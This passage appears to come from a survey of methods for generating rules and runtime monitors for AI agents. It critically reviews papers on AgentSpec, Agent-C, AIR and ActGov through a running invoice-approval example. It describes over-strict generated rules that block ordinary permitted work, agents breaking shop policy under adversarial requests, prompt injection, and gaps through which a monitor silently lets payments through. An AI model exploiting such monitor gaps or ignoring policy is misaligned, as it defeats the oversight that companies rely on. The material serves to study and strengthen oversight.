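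The main measure, Eval@1, is the share of attempts in which the scoring program runs without errors the first time and gives a meaningful result. A program fails if its scores are constant or all zero, if it runs on invented data, or if it treats the agent's own predictions as the correct answers. A program could still pass with the wrong criteria, for example if it checked the invoice agent for approvals "above 5,000 euros".

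| Method | What it reads | Eval@1, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Eval@1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | Code and traces | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| Coding assistant | Code only | 45.0% | 60.0% |
| Coding assistant | Code and traces | 17.5% | 35.0% |
| Coding assistant that plans first | Code and traces | 32.5% | 30.0% |
| EvalAgent | Code and traces | 62.5% | 65.0% |

Zhou and colleagues report a rise from 17.5% to 65% with EvalAgent, but the 17.5% came from a single prompt with no tools or second try. An ordinary coding assistant that read only the code reached 60%, two attempts out of 40 behind EvalAgent.

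Giving the same assistant traces as well as code cut its success rate from 60% to 35% with Sonnet and from 45% to 17.5% with Haiku. Zhou and colleagues suggest that traces are hard to parse, so there is more code to get wrong, and that the code-only figure is inflated because some of those programs ran on test stubs (stand-ins for the agent) instead of on real behaviour. The second explanation is odd, since a program that runs on mocked data should fail Eval@1 by the paper's definition.

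The result seems to reverse for quality. A model judge, Claude Opus 4.5, compared the scoring programs in pairs, and those written with traces won 73% of the time with Haiku and 77% with Sonnet, counting ties as half. Zhou and colleagues therefore advise using traces whenever they are available. But in the same paper they also write that adding traces lowered the quality of the evaluations. With Sonnet and generic requests, 14 of the 20 programs written from code alone used a model to judge the substance of the agent's work. With traces, only 9 did, and the assistant more often measured durations and counted calls instead.

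The paper doesn't reconcile these two findings. Its three human experts compared EvalAgent only with the assistant that plans first (and preferred EvalAgent in 79.5% of cases), so their judgments don't settle the matter either. A plausible explanation is that traces direct a model's attention to real behaviour but also lead it to measure whatever is easy to count. A bootstrap agent could likewise write a rule that the invoice agent makes at most six tool calls, which might be true of every sample but have no basis in company policy.

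The drop in Eval@1 is less worrying for a rules book, because much of the measure depends on getting code to run, and a plain-language document can't fail that way. Nine of EvalAgent's 14 failures with Sonnet came from leaving out one function that a library expected, and its score fell from 65% to 20% without current library documentation.

The assistant that plans first failed in more relevant ways. For a trip-planning agent, it wrote a program that counted matches with 30 action verbs, so "the museum was closed" scored as well as a detailed plan for a visit. For a career adviser, it planned to have experts rate answers from 1 to 5 but wrote code that looked for keywords. That plan was sensible, and a reviewer who read only the plan would have approved it.

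### Querying the program directly

A pipeline that can run the agent doesn't have to wait for an invoice of exactly 5,000 euros to turn up. Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecFirst*, tested this approach on ordinary software, 200 command-line programs that include FFmpeg and SQLite. A model called the spec agent receives a program's documentation and a copy that it can run but may not take apart. It chooses an input, observes the output and any error message, and uses what it has learned to choose the next input. Four kinds of query recur:

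- inputs at the limits of what the program accepts, such as empty or very long text
- malformed or missing inputs, to record the exact error
- options in combination, because the documentation usually describes them one at a time
- nearly identical inputs, to work out details of the output format.

The spec agent writes its findings into a specification, which a second model uses to rebuild the program from scratch. Hidden tests then compare the rebuilt program with the original. With GPT-5.5, adding a separate specification step raised the average pass rate from 59.0% to 65.1%. Across four models, the relative gain ranged from 6.9% to 21.3%, and the cost increased by 48% to 130%.

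Even with active querying, SpecFirst reached only 58% to 60% of the programs' lines, compared with 49% to 55% without the separate step. The spec agent decides when it has finished, and Chen and colleagues point out that no external check can establish whether a specification is complete. They also traced 50 failed tests to their causes. In 52% of them, the specification was right but the second model implemented it badly, and another 8% came from the test environment. The specification was at fault in the other 40%. It was too vague in 26% of the 50 tests, omitted the behaviour in 10% and described it wrongly in 4%, so a reviewer who looked only for false statements would have missed most of the specification faults.

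Three queries to the invoice agent, for 4,999.99, 5,000 and 5,000.01 euros, could locate the approval threshold, which 200 saved outputs did not determine. The company would have to run the queries on a test copy of the agent so that no money moved. The pipeline would infer that the agent pays 5,000 euros without approval, but not that the company objects to this.

Agents are also harder to query than the programs in this study, which always give the same output for the same input. If an agent skips a required approval in 1% of runs, the earlier formula implies that the pipeline would have to repeat the same query about 300 times for a 95% chance of seeing the fault.

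### Rules learned from labelled examples

Labels add what saved outputs lack, a person's judgement of whether each result was acceptable. An early method for turning such judgements into written rules comes from Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. The name refers to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique of training a model with a list of written principles. The inverse method starts from pairs of texts in which an annotator has marked the better one, and recovers principles that would explain the choices:

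1. A model sees one pair and the annotator's choice, and suggests principles such as "select the more polite output".
2. The method groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. A model applies each remaining principle to all the pairs, and the method counts how often the result matches the annotator's choice.
5. The method drops principles that don't help, along with any that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs, and keeps the best of the rest.

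This is Daikon's procedure with a looser test, since a principle can be kept despite some contradictions. Dropping rarely used principles makes sense for summarising taste but not for oversight. Step 5 would delete a rule about invoices for exactly 5,000 euros because it would apply to very few cases.

Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Unlocking Transparent Alignment Through Enhanced Inverse Constitutional AI for Principle Extraction*, found that the principles extracted by Inverse Constitutional AI were often "heavily tailored to the specific sample". One principle was to prefer the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. The later steps only filter principles and never rewrite them, so poor initial principles are hard to fix. Henneking and Beger asked the model for more general principles, chose the most central one in each group and, in a second version, showed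 the model three similar pairs at once. On data they built from five known principles, the original method reproduced 92% of the choices, and the changes added at most two points. On ordinary human preferences, the changes raised accuracy from 60.65% to 60.75% at best. Irrelevant principles, such as preferring cats to dogs, scored 56.6% on the same preferences, about four points below the learned ones.

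In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with six models and three datasets. A model applying the learned principles to new pairs matched the human choice 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers replaced that judge with a majority vote over the same principles, the two methods agreed on only 73% of pairs. Decisions therefore depend partly on how the principles are applied, and a company that tests its rules with one monitor and deploys another may get different decisions from the same text. The majority vote scored 69.5% on the pairs used for learning but 60.7% on new ones, which suggests that the chosen principles overfitted the examples. Rewriting weak principles using counterexamples raised the score on new pairs to 64.6%.

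Thareja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *MAC*, test each change to the rules before keeping it. Their main task is marking private information in documents, which is text classification and not agent oversight. One model applies the current rules to eight labelled documents. Another examines the errors and decides whether to add, edit or remove a rule, and a third drafts any new wording. The method then applies the new rules to the same eight documents and keeps the change only if the F1 score rises. It also checks successive versions on separate validation documents and returns the best one. (*AutoSpec* uses labelled traces in a related way, to revise rules that already exist.)

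The resulting rules are readable. One rule learned from the legal documents is to mark specific dates of personal events, such as "22 August 2003", but not "on a day in June". With 160 training documents per field and a 14-billion-parameter model, F1 reached 0.673 for legal documents, 0.455 for finance and 0.267 for healthcare, compared with 0.573, 0.447 and 0.120 for the best ready-made tools. MAC learned about nine rules on average, which was evidently not enough for the 49 fine-grained types of private information in healthcare.

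Each test set has only 16 documents, so these scores are unstable. Another comparison in the paper, apparently of the same method, gives about 0.73 for legal documents and 0.16 for healthcare. In the experiment closest to agent work, a small model had to call several tools in response to one request, and learned rules raised its accuracy from 82% to 87.5%. That benchmark measures whether the calls are correct and doesn't test whether they were authorised.

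Thareja and colleagues warn that new rules can conflict with old ones, and that if the score doesn't reflect the real goal, the method will learn rules that only raise the score. The method can also learn only from mistakes in its examples. If the invoice company labelled 160 random traces, they might well include no invoice for exactly 5,000 euros. Someone would have to add a trace where such an invoice was paid without approval and label it a violation. That one label could lead the method to change "above 5,000" to "5,000 or more".

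## Separating what the agent does from what it should do

The label in that last example comes from a person who knows the approval policy. A pipeline that reads only the agent's code and past outputs has no equivalent source, so the document it produces can describe the agent accurately and still be useless for finding the agent's mistakes.

### A faithful copy approves every mistake

Let *I* again be the runs that the people responsible for the agent would accept, and *A(S)* the runs a specification *S* allows. Let *B* be the runs the agent can produce.

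1. The pipeline copies *S* from the agent, so *S* allows whatever the agent does: *B* ⊆ *A(S)*.
2. The agent's mistakes are the runs that it can produce but that those people would reject: *B* \ *I*.
3. Each of these runs is in *B*, so *S* allows it.
4. A monitor that applies *S* rejects only runs that *S* does not allow. It therefore rejects none of the mistakes.

This holds no matter how many mistakes there are or how serious. At the invoice company, an auditor could give the agent an invoice for every amount from one cent to 10,000 euros and compare each result with the generated rulebook. All one million results would match, including the unapproved payment of exactly 5,000 euros.

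The argument depends only on step 1, and a team can end up there without copying any code. If the team deletes every rule that raises an alarm on the current agent, the remaining rules also allow whatever the agent does. *Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025) describes the same effect in ordinary software. Tools such as SpecGen revise a specification until it is consistent with the existing code. If that code has a bug, the specification describes the buggy program so precisely that it can't be used to find the bug.

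A copied specification can still reveal changes in the agent's behavior. If an update makes the agent pay 6,000 euros without approval, the monitor stops the payment. The specification can also reveal when the agent's model doesn't follow its prompt. If the pipeline copies an instruction from the prompt and the model doesn't follow it in some runs, those runs fall outside *A(S)*, so step 1 no longer holds. The airline agents that wrote to customers and called tools in the same message broke a rule of this kind. But if the instruction is wrong, the specification will be wrong too.

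### What the code reveals about intention

Source code also contains evidence of what its author wanted. In the invoice agent, this might be an error message that mentions "5,000 euros or more", or a second check elsewhere that uses `>=`. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues note in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* that comments and documentation may contain a lot of information about a program's purpose, but the program isn't guaranteed to match them. So even if a comment is an unreliable guide to what the code does, it may still be good evidence of intended behaviour. A pipeline should record it as evidence of intent and report any conflict with the code.

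In *Seeking Specifications*, Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (2025) tested whether a model can work out the intention behind faulty code. They used ordinary software, 50 small C programs, including 20 textbook exercises such as binary search, ten more complex famous algorithms and ten programs of mostly one or two lines. Each program came in four versions: the original, one with a subtle bug, one with function names replaced by placeholders, and one with both changes. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, wrote three formal specifications for each version, nearly 600 in total. The researchers mainly studied the reasoning text it produced before each specification.

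The model identified the purpose of almost every program, failing only three times, always on programs with both a bug and placeholder names. When the names were intact, it noticed the bug in 110 of 150 attempts, although the prompt did not mention bugs. It noticed the bug most often in the shortest programs (28 of 30) and least often in the famous algorithms (9 of 30). Replacing the names with placeholders made little difference to how often it noticed the bug.

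But noticing a bug did not lead the model to specify the right behaviour. One program was meant to check whether a word is a palindrome by comparing its first and last letters and working inwards. The buggy version starts one position too far right, so it compares the first letter with the invisible character that ends every string in C. DeepSeek-R1 described this error in its reasoning, decided that it had to annotate the code as given, and wrote a specification for the faulty program. Granberry and colleagues found a similar decision in every reasoning text they examined. When they changed the prompt to warn of possible bugs and ask for the intended behaviour, the specifications came closer to it.

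Granberry and colleagues claim in their introduction that reasoning models could almost always identify bugs and target the intended behaviour. Their results don't support this, because the model missed about a quarter of the bugs and specified the faulty behaviour unless prompted otherwise. They also give no success rate for the revised prompt. They warn that confirmation bias may have affected their analysis, since an earlier round with GPT-4 had given them expectations.

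The choice of programs limits the study more than any of this. A model trained on thousands of palindrome checkers can infer what one should do, and DeepSeek-R1 regularly identifies the algorithm in its reasoning. But the invoice amount at which a particular company requires a manager's approval isn't in any textbook. Both `>` and `>=` are sensible there, so nothing in the code would suggest a bug.

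Adding a written requirement helps less than one might expect if the model also sees faulty code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), another study of ordinary software, gave models both. The models wrote a syntactically valid specification consistent with the requirement for only about a quarter of the incorrect programs. In a smaller number of cases, the incorrect program satisfied the specification. With GPT-5.4-mini, more of these specifications followed the faulty code (17 and 21 in two test conditions) than were merely too weak to exclude the bug (12 and 13).

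One remedy is to infer the intention in a separate step. *Specification Vibing for Automated Program Repair* (2026) presents VibeRepair, a tool that fixes bugs in ordinary programs. A model first describes what the buggy code does, including its mistakes. In one example, the code splits an argument such as `-foo=bar` into an option and a value without first checking that the option exists. The model then infers what the programmer intended, rewrites the description to match and produces a fix from the new version. If the fix fails a test, the model uses the error message to revise the inferred intention. A bootstrap agent could likewise keep separate descriptions of the behaviour and the apparent intention, but the second would remain a guess without a failing test to correct it.

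Prompting a model to look past the code can also make it find faults that aren't there. According to *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), models asked to explain and fix code tended to assume defects even in correct programs. If the invoice company's policy were "above 5,000 euros", a prompt that warned of bugs might lead a model to wrongly change the threshold to "5,000 or more". The paper offers two remedies that separate reading the requirement from reading the code. In one, the model lists the requirement's obligations before checking the code against each of them. In the other, it summarises the requirement and the code independently, then compares the summaries.

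### Writing rules without seeing the code

A stricter separation hides the implementation from the model. Richter and Wehrheim tested this on ordinary Python functions in a task called NL2Contract. The model sees only a function's name, parameters and documentation, along with some context such as descriptions of the functions it calls. It then writes a contract of preconditions, which state what inputs are valid, and postconditions. A program called a verifier searches for a valid input whose result breaks a postcondition.

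In one example, a function converts a 24-hour time into the angles of a clock's hands, but its programmer forgot about the hours after noon. GPT-5 wrote a contract from the documentation, and the verifier found that the function gives a wrong result for 12:00. Preconditions matter here because when the model wrote only a postcondition, the verifier reported a problem with a time of minus one hour, which nobody would enter.

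The verifier found 14 of 31 real bugs from introductory programming tasks with the contracts from each of three models. This was partly the verifier's limit, since it could confirm only 19 of the bugs even with human-written specifications. But only 71.3% of GPT-5's contracts were sound, meaning that the verifier found nothing wrong when it checked them against a correct version of the program. Many of the others would have produced false alarms. Richter and Wehrheim add that the programs were simple and that the models may have seen them in training.

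They also found a conflict that closely resembles the invoice error. According to its documentation, a square-root function returns a result with an error smaller than a chosen tolerance, but the code also accepts an error equal to it. For the square root of 2 with a tolerance of 0.25, the function returns 1.5, whose square differs from 2 by exactly 0.25. A contract based on the documentation exposes the conflict but can't show which of the two is wrong. Richter and Wehrheim leave that decision to the developer, who may find either careless wording in the documentation or a serious flaw in the code.

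*SpecProbe* (Zhang, Wang and Zhai, 2025) applies the same idea to larger Java projects. A model reads a method's documentation and outlines of related classes, without their implementations, and writes a postcondition. SpecProbe then wraps the method in code that saves any values the check will need, runs the original method and tests the postcondition on the result. If the postcondition fails when the project's ordinary tests run the method, that is a sign that the documentation and behaviour differ. The pipeline revealed 80 of 726 historical bugs, or 11%.

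A violation can also mean that the postcondition is wrong. On the repaired versions of the programs, 72.3% of the first attempts by Zhang and colleagues' own model compiled, and 43.0% also passed all the tests. So about four in ten of the postconditions that compiled rejected code that the developers' tests accept. A company using this method would have to review many mismatches in which neither the code nor the documentation was wrong.

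For the invoice agent, the equivalent would be to give a model the written approval policy and a list of the agent's tools, but not the code with the threshold. The model would have a good chance of writing "5,000 euros or more", and comparing this with the code would reveal the conflict.

### Starting from design documents

Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) do something close to this for agents in *Policy-as-Prompt*, with evidence from two applications inside a company. One is for human resources (HR) and the other is for a security operations centre, a team that watches for cyberattacks. A model searches product requirements and technical designs for sentences that state a rule, then sorts the rules into four groups: inputs the agent may accept, inputs it must refuse, outputs it may give and outputs it must not give. A second model call checks each rule and its group, and the system then attaches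 examples from the documents. The result is a *policy tree* that links each rule to its source. One HR rule, for instance, limits the agent to resolved cases from a particular portal.

The separation from the implementation is incomplete, because the inputs also included prompts from the application's source code. If a prompt contains a wrong threshold, the error can enter the policy tree and will then pass the tree's checks. A pipeline that uses both kinds of source should at least check the rules from prompts against an independently written document.

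Security engineers wrote reference policies for comparison. Of the four models in the published results, OpenAI's o1 did best, finding 53.3% of the engineers' rules for the HR application and 19.4% for the security application. None of the other three found more than 17.8% for either. Every rule that Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted for the security application was genuine, but those rules covered only 2.8% of the reference policy. Hiding the implementation keeps its bugs out of the rules but does not ensure that the rules are complete.

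The models were also poor at sorting rules into the four groups. o1's average F1 score across the groups was 24.5% on the HR application and 13.0% on the security application. These errors are serious because moving a rule from "must refuse" to "may accept" reverses its meaning. All four models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

The engineers did not approve either policy outright, but Kholkar and Ahuja report that both went into use after minimal changes and saved the security team time. This is hard to reconcile with the recall figures, because if the models missed about half of the HR rules and four fifths of the security rules, a thorough review should have added many rules. The paper doesn't report how many missing rules the engineers restored, and the documents are confidential, so no one else can check them.

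A model may overlook rules in a policy and copy errors from code, so it makes sense for a pipeline to process the two separately and compare the results. A rule that appears only in the code might be a bug, a sound practice that nobody wrote down, or a policy rule that the model missed. For the domain experts whom Omran and colleagues have in mind, a list of these differences would be a better starting point than a finished rule book with no visible conflicts.

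### Asking people about concrete cases

Lahiri argues that a pipeline should put the remaining ambiguities to the user, and that it should choose its questions carefully because each one takes up the user's time. His main example is TiCoder, a system for ordinary programming that he helped to develop:

1. A developer describes a function in plain language, and a model writes several candidate programs along with possible tests.
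2. TiCoder looks for inputs on which the candidates give different outputs.
3. It shows the developer one such input with a proposed output, and the developer answers "yes", "no" or "undefined".
4. It discards the candidates that conflict with the answer and asks about another case.

Suppose a developer requests code to find the elements that two lists share. TiCoder might prompt the developer to say whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the developer answers "no", the code should list each shared element only once.

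In one study, 15 professional developers correctly judged whether AI-written code was right 84% of the time with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. They also reported less mental effort with the tool. The study was small and used benchmark problems, so it is weak evidence about rules for a company's agent.

Concrete cases help partly because general statements are easy to misread. Lahiri describes a formal specification for nearly the same task, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, but not every shared element to appear in the result, so a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it. A reviewer asked whether an empty list was the right answer for [1, 2] and [2, 3] would have seen the problem at once.

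*BeSpec* (2026) also looks for disagreement between programs. It generates varied programs from one structured specification, runs them all on the same inputs and records where they disagree, crash or depart from the predicted behaviour.

A pipeline for the invoice agent could compare two candidate approval rules, "above 5,000 euros" and "5,000 euros or more". They differ only for an invoice of exactly 5,000 euros. A finance manager can decide whether the agent should pay that invoice without approval, and doesn't need to read the code or the rules book to do so.

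The method produces questions only where its candidates differ, though. If a model wrote all of the candidates from the code, they would all pay 5,000 euros without approval and the question would never come up. The pipeline could create the difference on purpose by changing each comparison in the code, much as *POSTCONDBENCH* creates its mutants. For a large agent, this would produce many questions, most of them about cases nobody cares about. How to rank questions by the number of bugs they might prevent is an open problem, according to Lahiri. Another is how to specify software with side effects and changing state, which includes almost any agent that can make payments.

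### Questions that no file can answer

Even a written policy can leave a case open. Suppose the company's policy requires approval for "invoices of 5,000 euros or more", and an invoice comes to 4,500 euros before tax and 5,355 euros with 19% tax. A pipeline can find out which figure the code compares with the threshold, but not which one the company meant, and perhaps nobody there has thought about it. A manager who answered TiCoder's question about this invoice with "undefined" would be right, and the company would then have to decide which figure counts.

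Other policies exist only as habits. Before the company had an agent, a clerk may have held back every invoice from a supplier in a legal dispute with the company. If no file mentions this practice, a pipeline can't find it by comparing the code with the written policy or by checking where its candidate rules differ, so someone would have to interview the clerk.

The document's purpose also affects what belongs in it. *Fidelity Probes for Specification--Code Alignment* (2026), which is about modernising ordinary software, gives the example of a migration that redesigns a payment interface but keeps the rules for accepting payments and updating balances. The old code contains both the interface and the rules, and only the aims of the new system determine which parts are requirements. A company that wanted to build a new agent from a generated rules book would therefore first have to decide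 what the new agent should keep.

Sometimes the people responsible know what they want but disagree. The treasury department may want the agent to pay suppliers on the last permitted day, so the company keeps its cash for longer. The purchasing department may want to pay early in return for discounts. There is then no single set *I* for judging whether a rule is correct. If the code pays every invoice after 14 days, that number could be a compromise, one department's preference or an engineer's guess. A model could easily write a plausible justification for it. The generated document should instead give 14 days as the current behaviour and list the payment date as undecided until someone with authority over both departments chooses one.

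## Converting findings into rules that a monitor can enforce

Suppose the invoice company has settled that its policy requires a manager to approve every invoice of 5,000 euros or more before the agent pays it. A clerk could act on that statement, but a monitor's rule must also specify which event to watch for, what to check when it occurs and what to do if the check fails. A pipeline can get these details wrong even when the policy statement it starts from is right.

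### The approval rule in three parts

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a small language for rules of this kind. Each rule has a *trigger* (the event that activates it), a *check* (one or more conditions) and an *enforcement* (what the monitor does if all the conditions hold). In this format, the approval rule might look like this:

```
rule @approve_large_invoice
trigger
    release_payment
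check
    amount_at_least_5000
    !approved_by_manager
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

Just before the agent calls `release_payment`, the monitor evaluates the two conditions (the exclamation mark means "not"). If the amount is at least 5,000 and no manager has approved the invoice, the monitor pauses the agent and asks a person whether to continue. The rule only names the conditions. A developer or a model has to write a short Python function for each one, and those functions define most of what the rule means.

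Each part can lose some of the policy's meaning:

- The trigger names one tool. If the agent can also pay through a batch transfer, the rule never runs for those payments.
- The function behind `approved_by_manager` might only test whether the `approved_by` field contains a name, and so accept a clerk's. It might also accept an approval for another invoice, or one that a manager gave before the amount changed. The function for the amount might read the German-style figure "5.000,00" as five euros.
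- `user_inspection` asks whoever is using the agent, and that may be the clerk who wants the invoice paid. Another option in the language, `llm_self_examine`, hands the decision back to the model that proposed the payment.

These errors are easy to overlook because an AgentSpec rule intervenes only when every condition is true. A function that wrongly returns "false" lets the payment through without a message. The monitor in *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead blocks tool calls by default, allowing one only if it falls within the permissions for the user's task and breaks no other rule. A missing permission therefore blocks legitimate work, which the company would soon notice, whereas it might never notice a missing check.

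Some policies depend on earlier steps. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that enforces such policies. One of its rules for an online shop lets the agent look up an order only after a successful identity check, and only if the identified person owns that order. A similar rule for invoices could require that a manager approved the specific invoice earlier in the run, and could check the approver's role in the staff database. The maps of recurring actions that Cho and colleagues learned from traces couldn't express these rules, because the maps represented only the last action.

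It also matters when the monitor checks for harm. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) describe a monitor that checks after each action, has the agent undo any damage and then writes a new rule to block similar plans. This works for a file the agent copied into the wrong folder, but a company may not get a payment back. In tests with agents that write and run code, Xiao and colleagues treat the harm as irreversible in 18 of 25 risk categories.

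### Code or a model as the judge

AgentSpec runs its conditions as code. AIR, Agent Gym, and Kholkar and Ahuja's Policy-as-Prompt use rules in plain language, and a model decides whether they apply. For example, an AIR rule might describe a sensitive file in an unprotected folder, and the agent inspects its environment to judge whether that has happened.

Code is much faster. AgentSpec evaluated its conditions in one to three milliseconds on average, whereas AIR took 7 to 12 seconds to establish that an incident had occurred and made harmless tasks take at least 40% longer. Code also gives the same answer for the same input, but its author has to anticipate the inputs. To stop a household robot from pouring water on a laptop, AgentSpec uses a list of things that may get wet, and the robot can't water a plant that isn't on the list. Comparing a number with 5,000 clearly belongs in code, but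 it's harder to write code that decides whether a manager's reply of "fine, once the VAT is fixed" counts as approval.

Kamath and colleagues compared several ways of applying the same written policy. They used 115 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a public benchmark in which a model plays the customer of an online shop. The results below are for an agent running on Qwen3-32B, an open model.

| Safeguard | How it applies the policy | Runs that followed the policy | Tasks completed within the policy |
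|---|---|---|---|
| None | Relies on the agent | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard | A second model judges tool calls | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec | Hand-written rules run as code | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Agent-C | A logic solver checks hand-written rules | 100% | 53.3% |

The model judge prevented many breaches, but the agent completed fewer tasks with the judge than with no safeguard. This comparison probably favors code, because the judge has only 8 billion parameters and the people who ran the test built Agent-C and wrote the rules for both code-based systems. Still, larger models can't be relied on to apply a policy under pressure either. With no safeguard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the shop's policy in 93.0% of ordinary tasks but in only 23.5% of 17 tasks where the customer wanted something forbidden, such as a refund to a different account.

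A monitor can also combine code with a model's judgment. In ActGov, a model answers narrow questions, such as whether an account number came from the user or from an untrusted email, by choosing from a fixed list of answers. Code then makes the decision from those answers. *CONTEXTCOV* (Sharma, 2026) turns most rules into code and uses a model to judge only those that depend on a program's purpose. Because the model may be wrong, its verdicts produce warnings and don't block anything.

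For the invoice agent, code could compare the amount with the threshold and look up the approver's role, while a model classifies the manager's message as "approved", "refused" or "unclear". Only "approved" would release the payment. The model could still misclassify a message, but it couldn't change the threshold.

### Rules written from example violations

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a model can write AgentSpec rules. They gave OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, a description of each agent and its tools, along with three rules written by developers. For two of the three types of agent, the prompt also included examples of risky tasks, which made up 10% of the dataset. They used the other 90% for testing.

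- For agents that run code, 25 generated rules stopped 87.26% of the risky programs.
- For household robots, ten rules stopped 95.56% of the hazardous tasks.
- For self-driving cars, o1 saw no examples. Its six rules prevented violations in five of eight traffic scenarios.

The examples and the test tasks were separate but came from the same datasets, so the first two figures only show how well the rules handle tasks similar to the examples. For the robots, the researchers had also summarised ten safety guidelines from the dataset by hand before o1 wrote any rules. Even within these datasets, some rules fitted the examples too closely. The rules o1 wrote to protect configuration files tended to cover the files named in its examples and miss similar ones.

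Other rules were too strict. o1 turned a vague guideline about pouring liquids into a rule that banned pouring altogether, so the robot couldn't water a houseplant. Another of its rules made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres, whereas the hand-written rule adjusts the distances for following and overtaking.

It's hard to tell how common such false alarms were. Wang and colleagues report 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall for robots, but they describe the 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which is recall. If they swapped the two labels, about three in ten interventions were on harmless tasks.

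Xiao and colleagues ran a similar test of AIR with rules that GPT-5 wrote and nobody corrected. In 557 of the 750 tasks for code agents, the agent did the risky thing. The results list these tasks as "successes", a label that describes the agent's performance rather than the rules'. In the other 193, the agent refused or failed, so there was no incident to detect. The generated rules detected 84.56% of the 557 incidents, or about 471.

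The paper also has results for hand-written rules, broken down by category. Adding up the categories gives this comparison:

| Agent | Incidents detected, hand-written rules | Incidents detected, generated rules |
|---|---|---|
| Code agent | 95.6% of 567 | 84.6% of 557 |
| Household robot | 100% of 143 | 96.0% of 149 |
| Browser agent | 93.6% of 47 | 88.6% of 44 |

GPT-5 was also given risky tasks from the same datasets as the test tasks, and Xiao and colleagues don't describe a separate test set. It received only 20 to 25 examples for each type of agent, so direct overlap could affect about 3% of the code tasks but up to 12% of the browser tasks.

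The hand-written rules raised no false alarms on 85 harmless tasks, although the agents completed only 53 of them. The paper reports no such test for the generated rules. This is a serious omission because Xiao and colleagues found that some generated rules were too narrow, such as one that mentioned only a metal fork in a microwave, and others were too vague, such as one warning that a microwave may cause a fire. Some generated responses were impossible to carry out, such as restoring a file the agent had permanently deleted.

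AIR also writes rules after incidents, and the test of these rules was even easier because AIR had already seen the exact tasks. Xiao and colleagues ran the same 100 risky tasks three times and let AIR add or revise rules after each incident. For the code agent, incidents fell from 54 in the first round to 6 in the second and none in the third. This shows that the rules stop known incidents from recurring, but a rule that blocked every action would also have prevented them.

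### When the tasks change

ActGov defends agents against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email. A model drafts rules from tool descriptions and records of ordinary tasks and attacks. A solver then searches for any combination of conditions in which the draft would allow something that a list of safety requirements forbids. If it finds one, the model revises the draft.

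In the main experiment, GPT-5.5 refined the rules over ten rounds and people reviewed them. Zhang and colleagues then removed the human review, cut the process to five rounds and had three other models write rules from half of the training data. They tested each set of rules with the same agent on AgentDyn, a benchmark that includes office and shopping tasks.

At most 0.7% of attacks succeeded under any of the three sets of rules, compared with 8.6% against an undefended agent. But the sets differed in how much ordinary work they allowed. When there was no attack, the agent completed 53.3% of its tasks under DeepSeek-v4-pro's rules, and 31.7% and 28.3% under the other two sets. It completed 76.7% with no defence and 60.0% with the reviewed rules from the main experiment. The gap between 53.3% and 60.0% can't be attributed to the reviewers alone, because the main experiment also used a different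 model, more rounds and more data. When the training data was halved again, DeepSeek's result fell only to 50.0%, so the choice of model mattered more here than the number of examples.

These rules also had an advantage in testing. Zhang and colleagues split AgentDyn's 560 pairs of tasks and attacks into a training half and a test half, but those pairs come from only 60 user tasks. Every completion rate for AgentDyn without attacks is a multiple of one sixtieth, so the test probably included all 60 tasks, among them some whose records had helped to shape the rules.

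That advantage disappeared when Zhang and colleagues applied rules built on one benchmark to another. With rules built on the AgentDojo benchmark, the completion rate on AgentDyn tasks fell from 60.0% to 10.0%. With rules built on AgentDyn, the rate on AgentDojo tasks fell from 75.5% to 22.4%. No attack succeeded in either case. Zhang and colleagues consider this intended behavior, since the rules become restrictive in unfamiliar situations. But a company will switch off a monitor that blocks most ordinary work. An invoice company could have a milder version of this problem whenever it gives its agent a new tool.

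The solver doesn't help with this, because it only checks the rules against requirements somebody has already written. If those requirements contained the wrong threshold, the solver could validly prove that the faulty approval rule satisfies them.

### Rules written from policy text

Some companies have a written policy but few recorded violations. Kamath and colleagues tested this case by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the online shop's policy into Agent-C's language. With the small model Qwen3-8B as the agent, the generated rules gave exactly the same results as hand-written ones. Every run followed the policy, and the agent completed 42.11% of the tasks. They describe the input as the policy in plain language and mention no sample tasks, so this is a fairer test of translation than the tests with example violations.

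It's also narrow, covering a single agent and a single set of ordinary customer requests. Agent-C rejects any tool call that would break its rules, so every run satisfies whatever specification the system receives. The 100% is therefore evidence about the translation only if the researchers judged the runs against an independent version of the policy. The equal completion rate is more informative, because it suggests the extra checks Claude added did little harm. But a missing restriction would matter most when a customer tries to exploit it, and Kamath and colleagues report no results for the generated rules on their 17 adversarial tasks.

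ContextCov generates checks from the instruction files that developers write for coding agents. An instruction may apply to only part of a project, as when "Use pytest" appears under the headings "Backend" and "Testing". ContextCov therefore keeps the headings with each line and has a model rewrite the line as a complete sentence before generating a check for it. If the agent later runs a forbidden command, the monitor blocks the command and reports which instruction it broke, so the agent can try something else.

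Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 software projects. Agents complied with 88.3% of the constraints, compared with 67.0% when they only had the instructions in their prompt and 50.3% when a model reviewed their work and gave feedback. The generator works from the instruction files rather than sample bug fixes, so its design doesn't expose it to the test tasks in advance. But the 88.3% figure measures agents' compliance after up to five rounds of feedback, not the share of checks that faithfully translated the instructions. ContextCov also skips instructions that are too vague to enforce, and a company's policy may contain many of these.

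### Missing prohibitions and conditions

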